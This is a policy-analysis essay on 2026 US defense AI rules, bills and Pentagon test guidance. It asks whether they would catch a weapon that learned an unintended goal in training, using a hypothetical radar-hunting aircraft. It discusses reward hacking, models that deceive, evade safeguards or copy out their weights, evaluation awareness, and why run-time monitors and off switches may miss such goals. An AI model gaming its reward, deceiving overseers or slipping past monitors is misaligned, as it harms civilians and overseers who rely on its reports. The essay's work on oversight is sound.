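On January 9, 2026, the department issued three memoranda that put speed first in its use of AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for defense contractors. One of them, the new AI strategy, redefined "Responsible AI", the department's name for its program to put the 2020 principles into practice. GAO describes the term as now meaning the use of models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy also makes "objectivity" a main criterion for buying models.

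Neither change has much to do with detecting or stopping unintended behavior, and neither withdraws the principles, so the governable principle is still policy. GAO's October 2026 report still defines Responsible AI as the approach that implements the principles. The Pentagon also agreed with GAO's two recommendations for strengthening the program, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The 2023 directive, which reprints all five principles, remains the latest public version.

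Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that a related set of guidelines from 2021 was "a memo, right, at the end of the day" and not a department instruction. The 2020 principles also began as a secretary's memo, and the directive backs them only for AI in weapons. If a new version of the directive left the principles out, they would lose that backing.

The January strategy also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* calls this board central to the plan. The principles and the directive are both internal policy, so by this description the board could waive requirements in either.

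Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, came unusually close to the subject of learned goals in a speech that same month, when he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for the match between what a system aims at and what people want it to aim at, so a system that learns the wrong goal is a central example of imperfect alignment. Hegseth didn't define the word and may have meant something looser. If he meant it as researchers do, the department's leadership knows about the problem and has decided to accept some of the risk. That would make the directive's undefined "acceptable levels" more important.

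### The vocabulary of the presidential memorandum

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other parts of the government that work on national security. The White House organizes it around adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, all AI that these agencies adopt must be "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Each of the four adjectives has its own definition, which the governable principle never had.

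Reliability means performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". By that definition, the aircraft that hunts every transmitter is reliable on its test range, because it destroys only enemy radars there.

Robustness means keeping up "a level of performance" even outside the intended operating conditions. Whether it covers a goal acquired in training depends on how testers measure performance, because a system can keep its skill in a new place while pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose a group of the aircraft destroys all five enemy radars on the test range. Over the real coast there are five enemy radars and three civilian ones, and the group destroys all eight. If testers measure the share of enemy radars destroyed, the score is 5/5 in both places, and the aircraft look robust. If they measure the share of strikes that hit an enemy radar, the score falls from 5/5 to 5/8, or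 about 63%. The definition doesn't specify which measure to use, and only the second reveals the wrong goal, provided that testers include some civilian radars.

The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results, and to step in with "corrective action". This is close to the governable principle, but it puts more emphasis on responding after the fact. The principle requires an ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, whereas someone monitoring results may learn of an attack on the harbor radar only after the radar has been destroyed. Monitoring the aircraft's operation could give earlier warning if the people watching can see that it has labeled the radar civilian and is approaching anyway.

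Of the four definitions, steerability comes closest to addressing learned goals. It is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". The other three concern how well a system performs, or what people can do once they see the results. Neither version of the directive addresses a system's objectives and internal behavior so plainly. The nearest equivalent is the 2023 clause on "target selection and engagement logic", which applies only to weapons that go through senior review.

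Even so, a system could meet the definition and still have the wrong goal, because steerability is the ability to shape a system and doesn't guarantee that anybody has shaped it correctly. The radar-hunting aircraft was steerable in the sense that its engineers could have put civilian transmitters in the simulator and deducted points for attacking them. They didn't because they hadn't noticed that the two goals earned the same score. To catch the error, they would also have needed a way to find out which goal the aircraft had learned, and the White House doesn't require one.

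The phrase "a given set of objectives" is also somewhat unclear. The aircraft fails if the phrase means what the commander wants, but passes if it means the objective that engineers wrote into the training program, since the aircraft learned to do exactly what earned points. "Internal behavior" is no clearer. It might mean the calculations inside a neural network. But AI companies often call a chatbot steerable when it readily follows instructions about its tone or role, and a supplier could offer that as proof, even though a chatbot can follow such instructions very well and still have aims that nobody has checked.

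The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" is narrower than any of these. It covers preparing for, detecting and recovering from "performance degradation" or the loss or leakage of data, "including technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks". Those examples aren't exhaustive, but if an aircraft has had the wrong goal since the end of its training, its performance hasn't degraded. The directive's definition of failure avoids this gap by also covering a system that can't perform as intended. The White House included nothing similar. The memorandum never uses the term "incident response" in its public text after defining it, though the classified annex it calls for may.

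### What the memorandum leaves undone

The 2026 presidential order requires AI to be "designed to be" steerable, but it sets no measure or minimum level of steerability and makes no particular person responsible for showing or judging that AI meets the requirement. It orders the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI within 120 days, which was October 3. Two White House officials then review these methods before any publication. The methods could include a check for learned goals, but the order doesn't mention one. It specifically mentions "high-security AI systems", which suggests that protecting AI from intruders was a main concern.

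The agencies must also give priority to research on technologies that make AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This is useful, but the White House requires AI to be steerable a few pages earlier, so by ordering the research it seems to concede that more work is needed to meet that requirement. A planned test range for national security AI could also help if its designers included things that a weapon should not attack. The range is still only an item in a roadmap and depends on funding from Congress.

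The memorandum's preference for commercial and open-source AI creates a further gap. The auditor who found no civilian transmitters in the simulator could do so only because the simulator was available to inspect. When the department adapts a model that a company trained for the general market, most of the training has already happened elsewhere, and the White House does not require suppliers to disclose what data they used or what behavior they rewarded. The directive's rule on auditable data sources would still apply to weapons, but auditors can't check training records that the department didn't buy. Agencies are also under orders to make the most advanced models available "without delay".

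### Who may switch a system off

The same paragraph on assurance also restricts suppliers. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Having this capability is a breach even if the company never uses it.

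The governable principle requires that someone be able to disengage a misbehaving system but doesn't specify who. Under the memorandum, that person must work for the government. The two rules are compatible, and for weapons the change may be slight, since the directive already makes operators responsible for deactivating them. The change is larger for software that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can usually turn those servers off. To comply, agencies may need to hold their own copies of the software.

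This restriction matters for learned goals because the company that trained a model often knows the most about it. Suppose a supplier's engineers discover, while testing a similar product, that the targeting model they sold to the Air Force treats every transmitter as a target. They can warn the Air Force, but they can't suspend the model while officials process the warning. It is also unclear whether the government could authorize them in advance to suspend it. In the sentence, the words about knowledge and approval appear next to the ban on changing a system. If they apply only to changes, a company may be barred from keeping the ability to shut a system off, even with the government's approval.

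There are good reasons for the restriction. A company's remote switch gives enemies another target to hack, and a unit may be in more danger if its software stops working during a battle than if the software has a flaw. A company might also use the switch to block a lawful mission it dislikes. But these reasons are stronger against secret or unilateral switches than against one that the company and the government would have to use together.

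White House policy requires agencies to end contracts with companies that "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with it, although agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring (2026), another law firm, listed this among the main points for its clients. A supplier that reports a suspected bad goal wouldn't break any rule in the memorandum. The threat of losing contracts could in theory help, since a company that kept delivering AI that nobody could steer would also be acting against the policy. But an agency can see at once that a supplier has shut off its system, while a bad goal may stay hidden for years, so the threat will probably put more pressure on suppliers that are too quick to intervene than on those that are too slow.

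The restriction also makes the department's own ability to notice trouble more important, because an off switch is useful only if the department knows when to use it. The memorandum transfers control of the switch to the government, but not the supplier's knowledge of how it trained the system.

### The overdue update

The memorandum gave the secretary 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update the directive. As of December 5, no new version appears to be public. On December 2, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the Pentagon's timetable for its new drone command without mentioning an updated directive. Officials could have signed a new version without releasing it, although the department released both the 2012 and 2023 versions. Until a new version appears, the 2023 version is the one to use.

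Once the new version of the directive exists, the department must review it every year. CSIS describes this as the first fixed revision cycle in the directive's history. The 2012 version had a five-year deadline, but yearly reviews would give drafters more frequent chances to respond to what researchers learn about trained systems.

The White House gave only general instructions for the update. The new version must make the military's adoption of AI deliberate and limit it to systems that "respect the chain of command". It must also be consistent with the memorandum's policy, including the requirement that AI be steerable. In any ordinary sense of the quoted phrase, an aircraft that attacks a radar its commander wanted left alone fails that test. But the phrase could equally be aimed at companies that tell the military how it may use their products, and the restriction on suppliers makes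 that reading plausible.

Crowell & Moring thought the update might "radically" change the American approach to AI in war, but even a modest change would help considerably with learned goals. The drafters could add the definition of steerability to the directive and require testing for it in trials where the intended goal and the most likely wrong goals would lead a weapon to act differently. For the radar-hunting aircraft, that could be as simple as putting one civilian transmitter on the test range.

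## What Congress has enacted and proposed

The Pentagon can rewrite the directive and the governable principle on its own authority, but not a statute. Since late 2022, most successful federal lawmaking on AI has happened in the annual defense bill, as Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. That bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, sets military policy and would be the natural place to require a check for goals that a weapon acquired in training. In 2026, a few senators proposed wording that comes close to requiring one.

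### The fiscal 2026 act

In the act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress created a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing such systems and reducing their risks. It must also forecast how AI might develop toward AGI, analyze how connecting advanced AI to the department's networks would affect military commands, and produce a strategy with "ethical, policy, and technical guardrails" that keep people making the appropriate decisions and prevent misuse.

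The word "misuse" doesn't cover learned goals, because misuse is something people do with a system. The words about risk and human decision-making could cover them, and a committee that forecasts the path to AGI will probably come across the problem. But the committee's job is to produce policies, analyses and a strategy, which doesn't require any weapon to pass a new test. The focus on AGI also leaves out systems without general intelligence, such as the radar-hunting aircraft that learned to silence every transmitter.

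The same act requires the department to report waivers of the directive to Congress, so lawmakers can see when a weapon has skipped senior review. But if neither the reviewers nor the testers would have looked for a learned goal, lawmakers can infer little from a waiver about whether the weapon has one.

### The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in June 2026 with a draft of the next defense act that would "essentially" ban lethal force by autonomous systems without appropriate human judgment, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). But the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

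The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the Senate committee's proposal, which would write the directive's review process into law. Designers would have to let operators supervise a weapon, stop an attack and take manual control through fail-safes. They would also have to give operators enough monitoring data and keep records of how the weapon selected its targets.

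Putting the reviews into law would stop the department from dropping them when it next rewrites the directive, but it would also preserve their gaps. The critic Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal (2026) that codifying the directive is necessary but insufficient, and that oversight needs more specific rules to be "meaningful rather than ceremonial". In the same article, Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, said that as systems become more autonomous, "the decisions that developers make ultimately drive outcomes". For a trained weapon, those decisions include how to score it in training and which situations to train it on, and the directive does not specifically require reviewers to examine either.

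The committee also borrowed the directive's standard for tests. The director of operational test and evaluation, who oversees the Pentagon's realistic trials, would have to ensure that weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change tactics in response to the weapon. The civilian harbor radar doesn't adapt to the aircraft, so tests against such enemies might not show what the aircraft does when it encounters that kind of radar.

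The committee was stricter on nuclear weapons and would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. Such a ban works whatever goal a system has learned, because the system has no chance to act on that goal. Nobody on the committee proposed to treat conventional weapons the same way.

### The governable principle as a statute

Most of the committee's language comes from a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, senior Democrats on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee and the Armed Services Committee. The bill would make the governable principle a legal duty, with some changes (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). It would require human operators to "retain the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences or behaviors" and to keep a means to disengage or deactivate systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior".

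Coons and Reed's bill requires operators to have these abilities, whereas Esper's version left open whether the department or the machine must have them. The bill's approach suits an aircraft with a working radio link, whose operator might see it turn toward a radar it has labeled civilian, but not the air-to-air missile that nobody can reach after launch. Read strictly, the bill would rule out such a missile unless an exemption applied, and an automatic cutoff wouldn't obviously count as "human intervention".

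Adding "behaviors" to "consequences" is a small improvement, since an operator could have grounds to intervene while the aircraft was still planning its route, before it had harmed anything. As in the original principle, the cause of the behavior doesn't matter, so the bill would give the broad reading of the Pentagon's rules the force of law. But it wouldn't require anyone to look for a learned goal.

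### Three other Senate bills

Three Democratic senators each introduced a bill in early June, and the Senate referred all three to the Armed Services Committee. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), Mark Kelly the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682), and Adam Schiff the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), also called the HALO Act.

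| Sponsor | Systems covered | Approval | Wording closest to a learned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand | "High-consequence" AI, including autonomous weapons, support for lethal targeting and some cyber operations | One official, at least an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, before deployment | "Unauthorized autonomous action" |
| Kelly | Autonomous weapons and other military AI | The director of operational test and evaluation certifies weapons that can attack without human supervision | "Unintended or anomalous weapon system behavior" |
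| Schiff | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to suggest, rank or attack targets | Senior officials, before development and again before fielding, with some exceptions | Limits that the system "may not expand or modify" by itself |

The committee took substantial parts of its draft from Kelly's bill, which makes the details of that bill worth reading closely.

### When the fail-safe applies

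Kelly's proposal would require fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control when a system is "degraded, jammed, spoofed, or under adversarial attack". "Degraded" suggests damage or a fault, and the other three conditions involve an enemy. The aircraft with the wrong goal meets none of these conditions as it approaches the harbor radar. Its sensors and link work normally, and its software has not changed since it left the factory. Engineers who designed a fail-safe to match this clause would look for jamming and false signals, which the aircraft would not show.

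Another clause in Kelly partly makes up for this by requiring a way for commanders or operators to intervene in an attack or end it for any reason. But a person would then have to notice the problem without a warning from the fail-safe. Both clauses apply only "when appropriate given system design", so a weapon designed without a link might not have to meet either.

The Arms Control Association mentions no such conditions in its summary of the committee's fail-safe rule. If the committee copied Kelly's wording in full, its draft has the same gap. Deleting the list of conditions would close the gap and require little extra work on a weapon that already has manual controls.

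Kelly's testing rules have a similar emphasis. Before a weapon that can attack without supervision enters service, an independent red team would have to try to manipulate it as an enemy might, for instance by jamming or deceiving it. The director would also have 18 months to publish test standards, with benchmarks for reliability, robustness, security and how well people and machines work together. None of these categories clearly includes a check on the weapon's goals, though the director could add one under robustness.

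### The incident repository

The repository is the most useful part of Kelly's bill for learned goals, and the committee adopted a version of it. The department would use it to collect reports of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, describes it as a way to track when AI systems "break down". That description is narrower than Kelly's text, which has a separate entry for malfunctions. Kelly's bill would also require a report whenever a system selects targets contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed".

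If an operator called off the aircraft two minutes before it reached the harbor radar, the crew would have to report it under Kelly's bill. They would have to do so even though nothing had broken down and there had been no unintended engagement, since the aircraft never used force.

One report might not reveal much, since the crew could easily assume that the aircraft had mistaken the harbor radar for an enemy one. But suppose six crews report similar cases over a month, and an analyst who compares the records finds that the aircraft had correctly labeled all six radars as civilian. Misidentification would then be an unlikely explanation. Kelly's bill would make this comparison possible by requiring records of target selection data and "decision logic". It is unclear what those records would contain if the aircraft used a single network that produces no labels.

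Kelly wants the department to copy aviation's safety reporting systems and let operators raise concerns about reliability without fear of reprisal. But people can report only what they recognize as wrong. If everyone believes that a destroyed transmitter belonged to the enemy, nobody will report the strike. Most reports would also come from weapons already in service, when many copies may share the same goal.

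The House also took up incident reporting. Its Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* began with subcommittee proposals on reporting AI incidents and updating the department's autonomy policy.

### Behavior that needs no enemy

Gillibrand's bill comes closest to naming an emergent goal. It would require notice of "covered incidents". Many of these concern security, such as the theft of a model, foreign spying or tampering with training data. But the definition also covers "materially concerning model behavior", including deceptive behavior, evasion of safeguards and "unauthorized autonomous action". It separately includes cases in which a model tries, on its own, to copy its weights (the numbers that training produced) out of the system that holds them.

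This behavior can occur without a broken part, a careless operator or an enemy, and the directive's list of causes of failure includes nothing comparable. Gillibrand describes the behavior without saying what causes it, but it is what one would expect from a system that competently pursues an aim of its own.

"Unauthorized" is also a different test from "unintended". If the commander's order authorizes attacks on enemy radars only, destroying the harbor radar is both unauthorized and unintended. If a hurried staff officer writes "radars in the search area" instead, the same strike is arguably authorized, even though nobody wanted it. Gillibrand's entry would probably cover that case too, because it ends with "other behavior" that poses a significant risk.

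The harder problem is that the aircraft's software may fall outside the definition altogether. Gillibrand's "covered contractors" supply frontier models, meaning general-purpose or other large-scale models that the secretary of defense designates as important to national security. It would be odd to designate a small network that a weapons company trained to hunt radars, so the strongest wording in any of these bills would mostly apply to chatbots and AI agents rather than to software like the aircraft's.

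For those models, the bill would fill a gap in the June presidential memorandum by getting more of the supplier's knowledge to the government. Engineers who discovered that their model deceived its users would have clear reason to think the supplier must tell the department. But the entry may have a loophole, because it covers only behavior "not previously disclosed to the Department". A supplier could warn at the start that its model sometimes ignores instructions, and later argue that it had already disclosed a serious case.

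Gillibrand's rules for approving systems are less striking but would cover more weapons. Before a system was deployed, officials would have to ensure that the department had documented its "known limitations, failure modes, and assumptions". For the aircraft, a complete list would include the assumption that every transmitter it detects belongs to the enemy, since that was true throughout its training. Anyone who compared that assumption with a map of the coast would see that it doesn't hold there. Her rules would also require fallback procedures for "anomalous behavior", a broader trigger than Kelly's.

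Her bill isn't consistent on this point. It would let the secretary add other kinds of AI to the high-consequence category if they might do grave harm when a system "malfunctions, is misused, or is employed outside approved constraints". That is almost exactly the older view, in which harm comes from either a broken machine or a person's mistake. The inconsistency matters little for autonomous weapons, because the bill names them separately. It also names AI for lethal targeting and for cyber operations that reach beyond the department's own networks, where the directive has gaps.

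### Limits that a system may not change

Schiff stays closer to the directive, rewriting its clauses. His definition of an unintended engagement covers force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators didn't mean to target, which restores the 2012 phrase whose removal Human Rights Watch regretted. He would also require AI in weapons to follow the five ethical principles as they stood on January 1, 2025. The department could still revise its principles after giving the public 30 days' notice, but the law would continue to refer to the January 2025 version.

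His most relevant addition would require designers to build in constraints on a weapon's actions, targets, area, time and context that the system "may not expand or modify without explicit human authorization". This wording covers changes that the weapon itself might make to its constraints. But the aircraft with the wrong goal needn't expand anything, since it may have learned a wider set of targets than its commander had in mind. The rule would help only if engineers enforced the constraints outside the trained software, because the error arose in training.

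Schiff also brings back the 2012 rule for lost radio links and extends it to autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications fail, the weapon may attack only targets that an operator has already selected. The radar-hunting aircraft would have to hold its fire as soon as it lost contact, because its operator gave it an area to search rather than a particular radar to destroy. The rule protects the harbor radar against all four causes of a wrong attack. It also removes much of the reason for having the aircraft, since an enemy with radars to defend could disarm it simply by jamming its link, and probably would.

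The bill would generally require senior approval for semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to handle targets. This would cover the missile that learned to abandon its operator's chosen target, which does not need senior review today. Schiff's monitoring rule is weaker and has the same gap as the directive's, because it would require officials to look only for changes in a weapon's design or environment.

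In July, Don Beyer and three other House members introduced the bipartisan *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), which appears to describe the same bill, reports that commanders would have to check AI-generated targets against a source that doesn't use AI. The rule would last five years and exempt missile defense. Such a check doesn't depend on anyone knowing what the AI has learned. If a surveillance drone reports a school bus as a hostile vehicle, a scout with binoculars can catch the error, whether it came from a cracked lens or a bad goal acquired in training. The check would be slow, however, and hard to apply to a weapon that finds its own targets in flight.

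### Senator Gallego's questions

On June 12, a week after the president ordered the update to the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to warn against a hasty rewrite. He objected to the 90-day deadline and to the plan to adapt commercial and open-source AI, and asked Hegseth to answer six questions by June 26 (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

Gallego asks how the new directive will prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that results from an AI system's targeting recommendations. He asks what protects civilians in countries that host American forces, and which staff will work on civilian harm. He also asks whether adversaries might provoke accidents to get allies to close their bases to the United States. Another question is how the department will stop enemies from manipulating weapons into hitting the wrong people. His remaining question is about briefings for allies.

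A goal learned in training could cause friendly fire or civilian harm, but the only cause Gallego singles out is enemy manipulation. An official could answer all six questions in good faith by describing better defenses against spoofing, clearer procedures and a larger civilian harm office, without considering what goals a weapon had learned. Gallego was writing about the risks of a rushed policy and had no particular reason to list technical causes. Still, his letter shows which dangers came to mind for a senator worried about these weapons.

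### Where the fiscal 2027 act stands

The Senate did not debate its committee's draft in the summer. The motion to take it up was withdrawn on July 23, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. By mid-October, the full House had passed its own bill, while the Senate still had only the committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

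On December 8, the House Armed Services Committee released the final 4,110-page text of the FY2027 NDAA (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). It was not yet law. The House Rules Committee planned to consider it the next day, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a bill to keep the government open. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year since 1961, so some version will probably pass.

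The final text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, keeps a section from the Senate committee's bill, S. 4784, on an alternative way of testing certain weapons programs. The committee's separate rules on autonomous weapons date from June, and the negotiators may have changed or dropped them since. For learned goals, the most important questions are whether the repository still includes near misses and whether the fail-safe still activates only after an enemy attack or a fault.

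## What Pentagon test guidance asks for and what testing can prove

Pentagon testers have several hundred pages of guidance on AI and autonomy. They need it because the directive requires them to analyze emergent behavior but doesn't explain how. The practical question for the radar-hunting aircraft is whether anything in that guidance would lead a tester to put a civilian transmitter on the test range.

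### The documents testers work from

Instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to a webinar by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center. Programs can ignore a guidebook without permission, but a program on the oversight list of the director of operational test and evaluation needs the director's approval to depart from the main manual on testing AI.

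The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which Hicks signed in June 2022, sits above both, and the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pathway. A two-page official summary, the Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI)* (2022), lists six tenets for putting the ethical principles into practice. The tenet closest to testing calls for "real-time monitoring, algorithm confidence metrics, and user feedback". A confidence metric is a number for how sure the software is of its answer. That could help with the fishing boats, because the software might give their new radar a low score as an enemy signal. It wouldn't help with the harbor radar, which the aircraft can label as civilian with complete confidence and still attack. None of the six tenets deals with a system's goals.

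The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the most detailed binding rules. It covers operational tests (trials under realistic conditions) and live fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. For details on the five ethical principles, it refers testers to the Responsible AI Toolkit, a 2023 collection of working materials.

The Department of Defense office that oversees testing during development issued its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* that September. The second guidebook covers machines that act physically, but not software that only advises people. The office recommends applying the directive's principles to every autonomous system, armed or not. A tester who followed that advice would also analyze the surveillance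 drone's emergent behavior, even though the directive doesn't cover the drone.

No replacement for the 2024 manual appears to be public. The department issued a new test manual in early 2026, but it concerns cyber testing (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). The president ordered test methods by October 3, but outsiders may never learn much from them, because the White House asked for them "at appropriate classification levels", with publication only "where appropriate".

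### A manual that leaves out reinforcement learning

Engineers trained the radar-hunting aircraft by reinforcement learning, in which a system makes a series of choices and earns a score based on the results. In supervised learning, by contrast, each training example comes with a correct answer, such as a radar signal that a person has labeled by type.

The Department of Defense's manual concentrates on supervised learning, which it describes as the most mature area for its procedures. It leaves out reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced AI, which the department intends to add once test procedures for them mature. The manual would therefore fully cover the part of the aircraft's system that labels signals, but not the part that decides what to do about a civilian radar. The labeling part would pass, because it labels the harbor radar correctly.

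The lack of a method doesn't excuse anyone from testing the aircraft, because the directive's requirements still apply. It is also arguably better to admit that a method doesn't exist than to prescribe a bad one. But the gap is a practical problem, since the Department of Defense's AI guidebook lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the applications of reinforcement learning.

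The same guidebook calls this problem "reward hacking," which means that a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. For systems trained by reinforcement learning, the department describes detecting and diagnosing reward hacking as a key job of developmental testing. It compares the problem to an office that rewards workers for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy forms.

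In a longer example, a detector for chemical weapons is trained to a score that depends mostly on catching every attack, or its contractor is paid mostly for that. Training will then produce a detector that raises so many false alarms that troops can't use it. The department therefore wants testers to find out what the developers are maximizing and what incentives the contractor has, and to warn the program manager if either doesn't match the mission. A tester who did this for the aircraft would learn that it earned a point for any transmitter that went silent, and could see before any flight that this doesn't match "destroy enemy radars." This is about as close as Pentagon guidance comes to the check that the directive lacks.

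It still isn't quite a check for emergent goals, because a system can learn the wrong goal from a good score. Suppose the engineers had given the aircraft one point for each enemy radar it silenced and taken away ten for each civilian one. A tester who examined that score would find nothing wrong with it. But because the simulator had no civilian radars, the aircraft would never have lost the ten points, and training could still have produced the goal "silence every transmitter".

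To catch this, the tester must also look at the practice situations. The Department of Defense covers this in a different chapter of the guidebook, where people who validate training data must ask whether the data "fully cover the intended mission space". Someone has to combine the two questions, and may also need a contract that gives the government access to the data. The guidebook's discussion of reward hacking is only two paragraphs long, and the department promises more on reinforcement learning in a later edition.

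The guidance has less to offer on deception. The Department of Defense's manual requires live fire tests to include "evasion", meaning attempts by other people to fool the AI. Its procedures don't mention reward hacking or an AI that misleads its operators or testers. Neither guidebook's table of contents lists deception by the system or evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook does warn of "misalignment", but it means a mismatch between what people expect of a machine and what the machine can do. That doesn't describe the problem with the aircraft, which is capable of leaving the harbor radar alone.

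### How "governable" becomes a check

Esper's wording left it unclear whether the department or the machine must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. The two Department of Defense test offices have answered this differently. The AI guidebook assigns the ability to the "employing forces", the people who use the system, while the manual's glossary defines governable AI as AI that itself has the ability. Testing the aircraft's operator would satisfy the first reading but not the second.

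The Department of Defense's guidebook breaks the "governable" principle into four tasks for testers: find ways to identify and diagnose undesired behavior, assess the system's potential for such behavior, evaluate how well people and the AI work together, and assess the means of disengaging the system. Assessing the potential for undesired behavior is the most demanding task, because it includes what the system would do in situations nobody has tried, and that depends on the goal it learned.

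The Department of Defense's requirements for operational testers are more practical. Testers must support monitoring of fielded systems, for example with "automated alert or disengage systems" and the ability to go back to an earlier version or a safer mode. This restores the automatic disengagement that the Defense Innovation Board proposed in 2019 and Esper dropped. Going back to an earlier version helps if an update caused the problem, but not if the aircraft has had the wrong goal since its first training run, because the earlier version has that goal too.

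Run-time assurance is a more elaborate safeguard. Engineers pair the trained model with a simpler and more dependable controller, and a decision module switches between them during operation. The Department of Defense suggests four questions that the module might consider:

- Was the system's current state rare or unknown during training?
- Is the input outside the range that training and testing covered?
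- Is the output outside the range seen in training?
- Would a very small change in the input change the output?

Whether this saves the harbor radar depends on what the module measures. If its inputs include the civilian label, which never appeared in training, the module would hand control to the backup, which might fly the aircraft home. If it measures only frequency, signal strength and bearing, the harbor radar's readings may resemble those from training. The command to attack would also be familiar from training, since the aircraft gave it thousands of times in the simulator.

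All four questions concern whether the model is operating in conditions similar to those in its training, but a system can pursue a wrong goal in those conditions too. The surveillance drone that learned to report doubtful vehicles as hostile did so on ordinary roads throughout its training, so an alarm for unfamiliar conditions would not go off when it did the same in service.

Run-time assurance also needs its own tests. The department wants testers to verify that the module detects when the model is unreliable, that it switches in time, that the backup can do the job, and that the two don't produce new emergent behavior together. If the backup is a person, testers must consider fatigue and attention.

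The remaining safeguard is the off switch. The Department of Defense's manual tells operational testers to evaluate whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior, though it sets no time limit. In a useful drill, testers would make the aircraft turn toward a civilian radar without warning the operator, while otherwise flying perfectly, and measure how long the operator takes to notice and stop it. If every drill involves a lost link or an erratic flight path, operators will learn to look for signs of malfunction, which an aircraft with the wrong goal doesn't show.

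### From the written requirement to the fielded weapon

Testing starts with requirements, long before the system is built. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook warns that requirements for autonomous behavior are often too broad, too narrow, incomplete or untestable. The requirement "Destroy 90% of enemy radars in the search area" is easy to test, but it omits the harbor radar. Testing against "Attack no transmitter that the software has labeled civilian" would be just as easy and would expose the wrong goal, provided someone thought to include that requirement.

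Developers then need a number to measure progress. For reinforcement learning, the Department of Defense notes that no generic measure exists beyond "success rate", so each program must devise its own. An aircraft that silences everything has the same success rate as one with the intended goal. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says more generally that technical measures of a system may not reflect how well it performs in operations.

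The next step is to define the conditions in which the weapon will operate. Testers call the range of conditions in which they understand the system "coverage". The Department of Defense points out that repeating the same test adds little coverage, and it lists conditions that might vary. These include weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces who aren't taking part and "spectrum-related traffic", which would include other people's radio and radar signals. A tester who worked through that list might well put a civilian transmitter on the range, even without knowing about emergent goals.

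Ten factors with five settings each give 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. Combinatorial testing, one technique in the Department of Defense's manual, reduces the number of trials by covering interactions between only a few factors at a time. A few dozen well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings. But the method only combines the factors that testers choose. If the owner of the transmitter isn't one of the ten, even testing all ten million combinations won't include a civilian radar.

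Simulation lets testers run many trials. But it can repeat the original mistake if they use the simulator the aircraft trained in, because that simulator contains only enemy transmitters. For the systems it covers, the manual addresses this problem well. It requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data, and it bars them from showing that set to the developers. The set must include new kinds of examples as well as familiar ones.

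Keeping the test data secret matters because developers may repeat the training until a model reaches the required scores. If every run produces a bad model with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes in 20 runs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Hidden data guard against such lucky passes, but they can expose a wrong goal only if they include a situation in which it leads to a different action than the right goal would.

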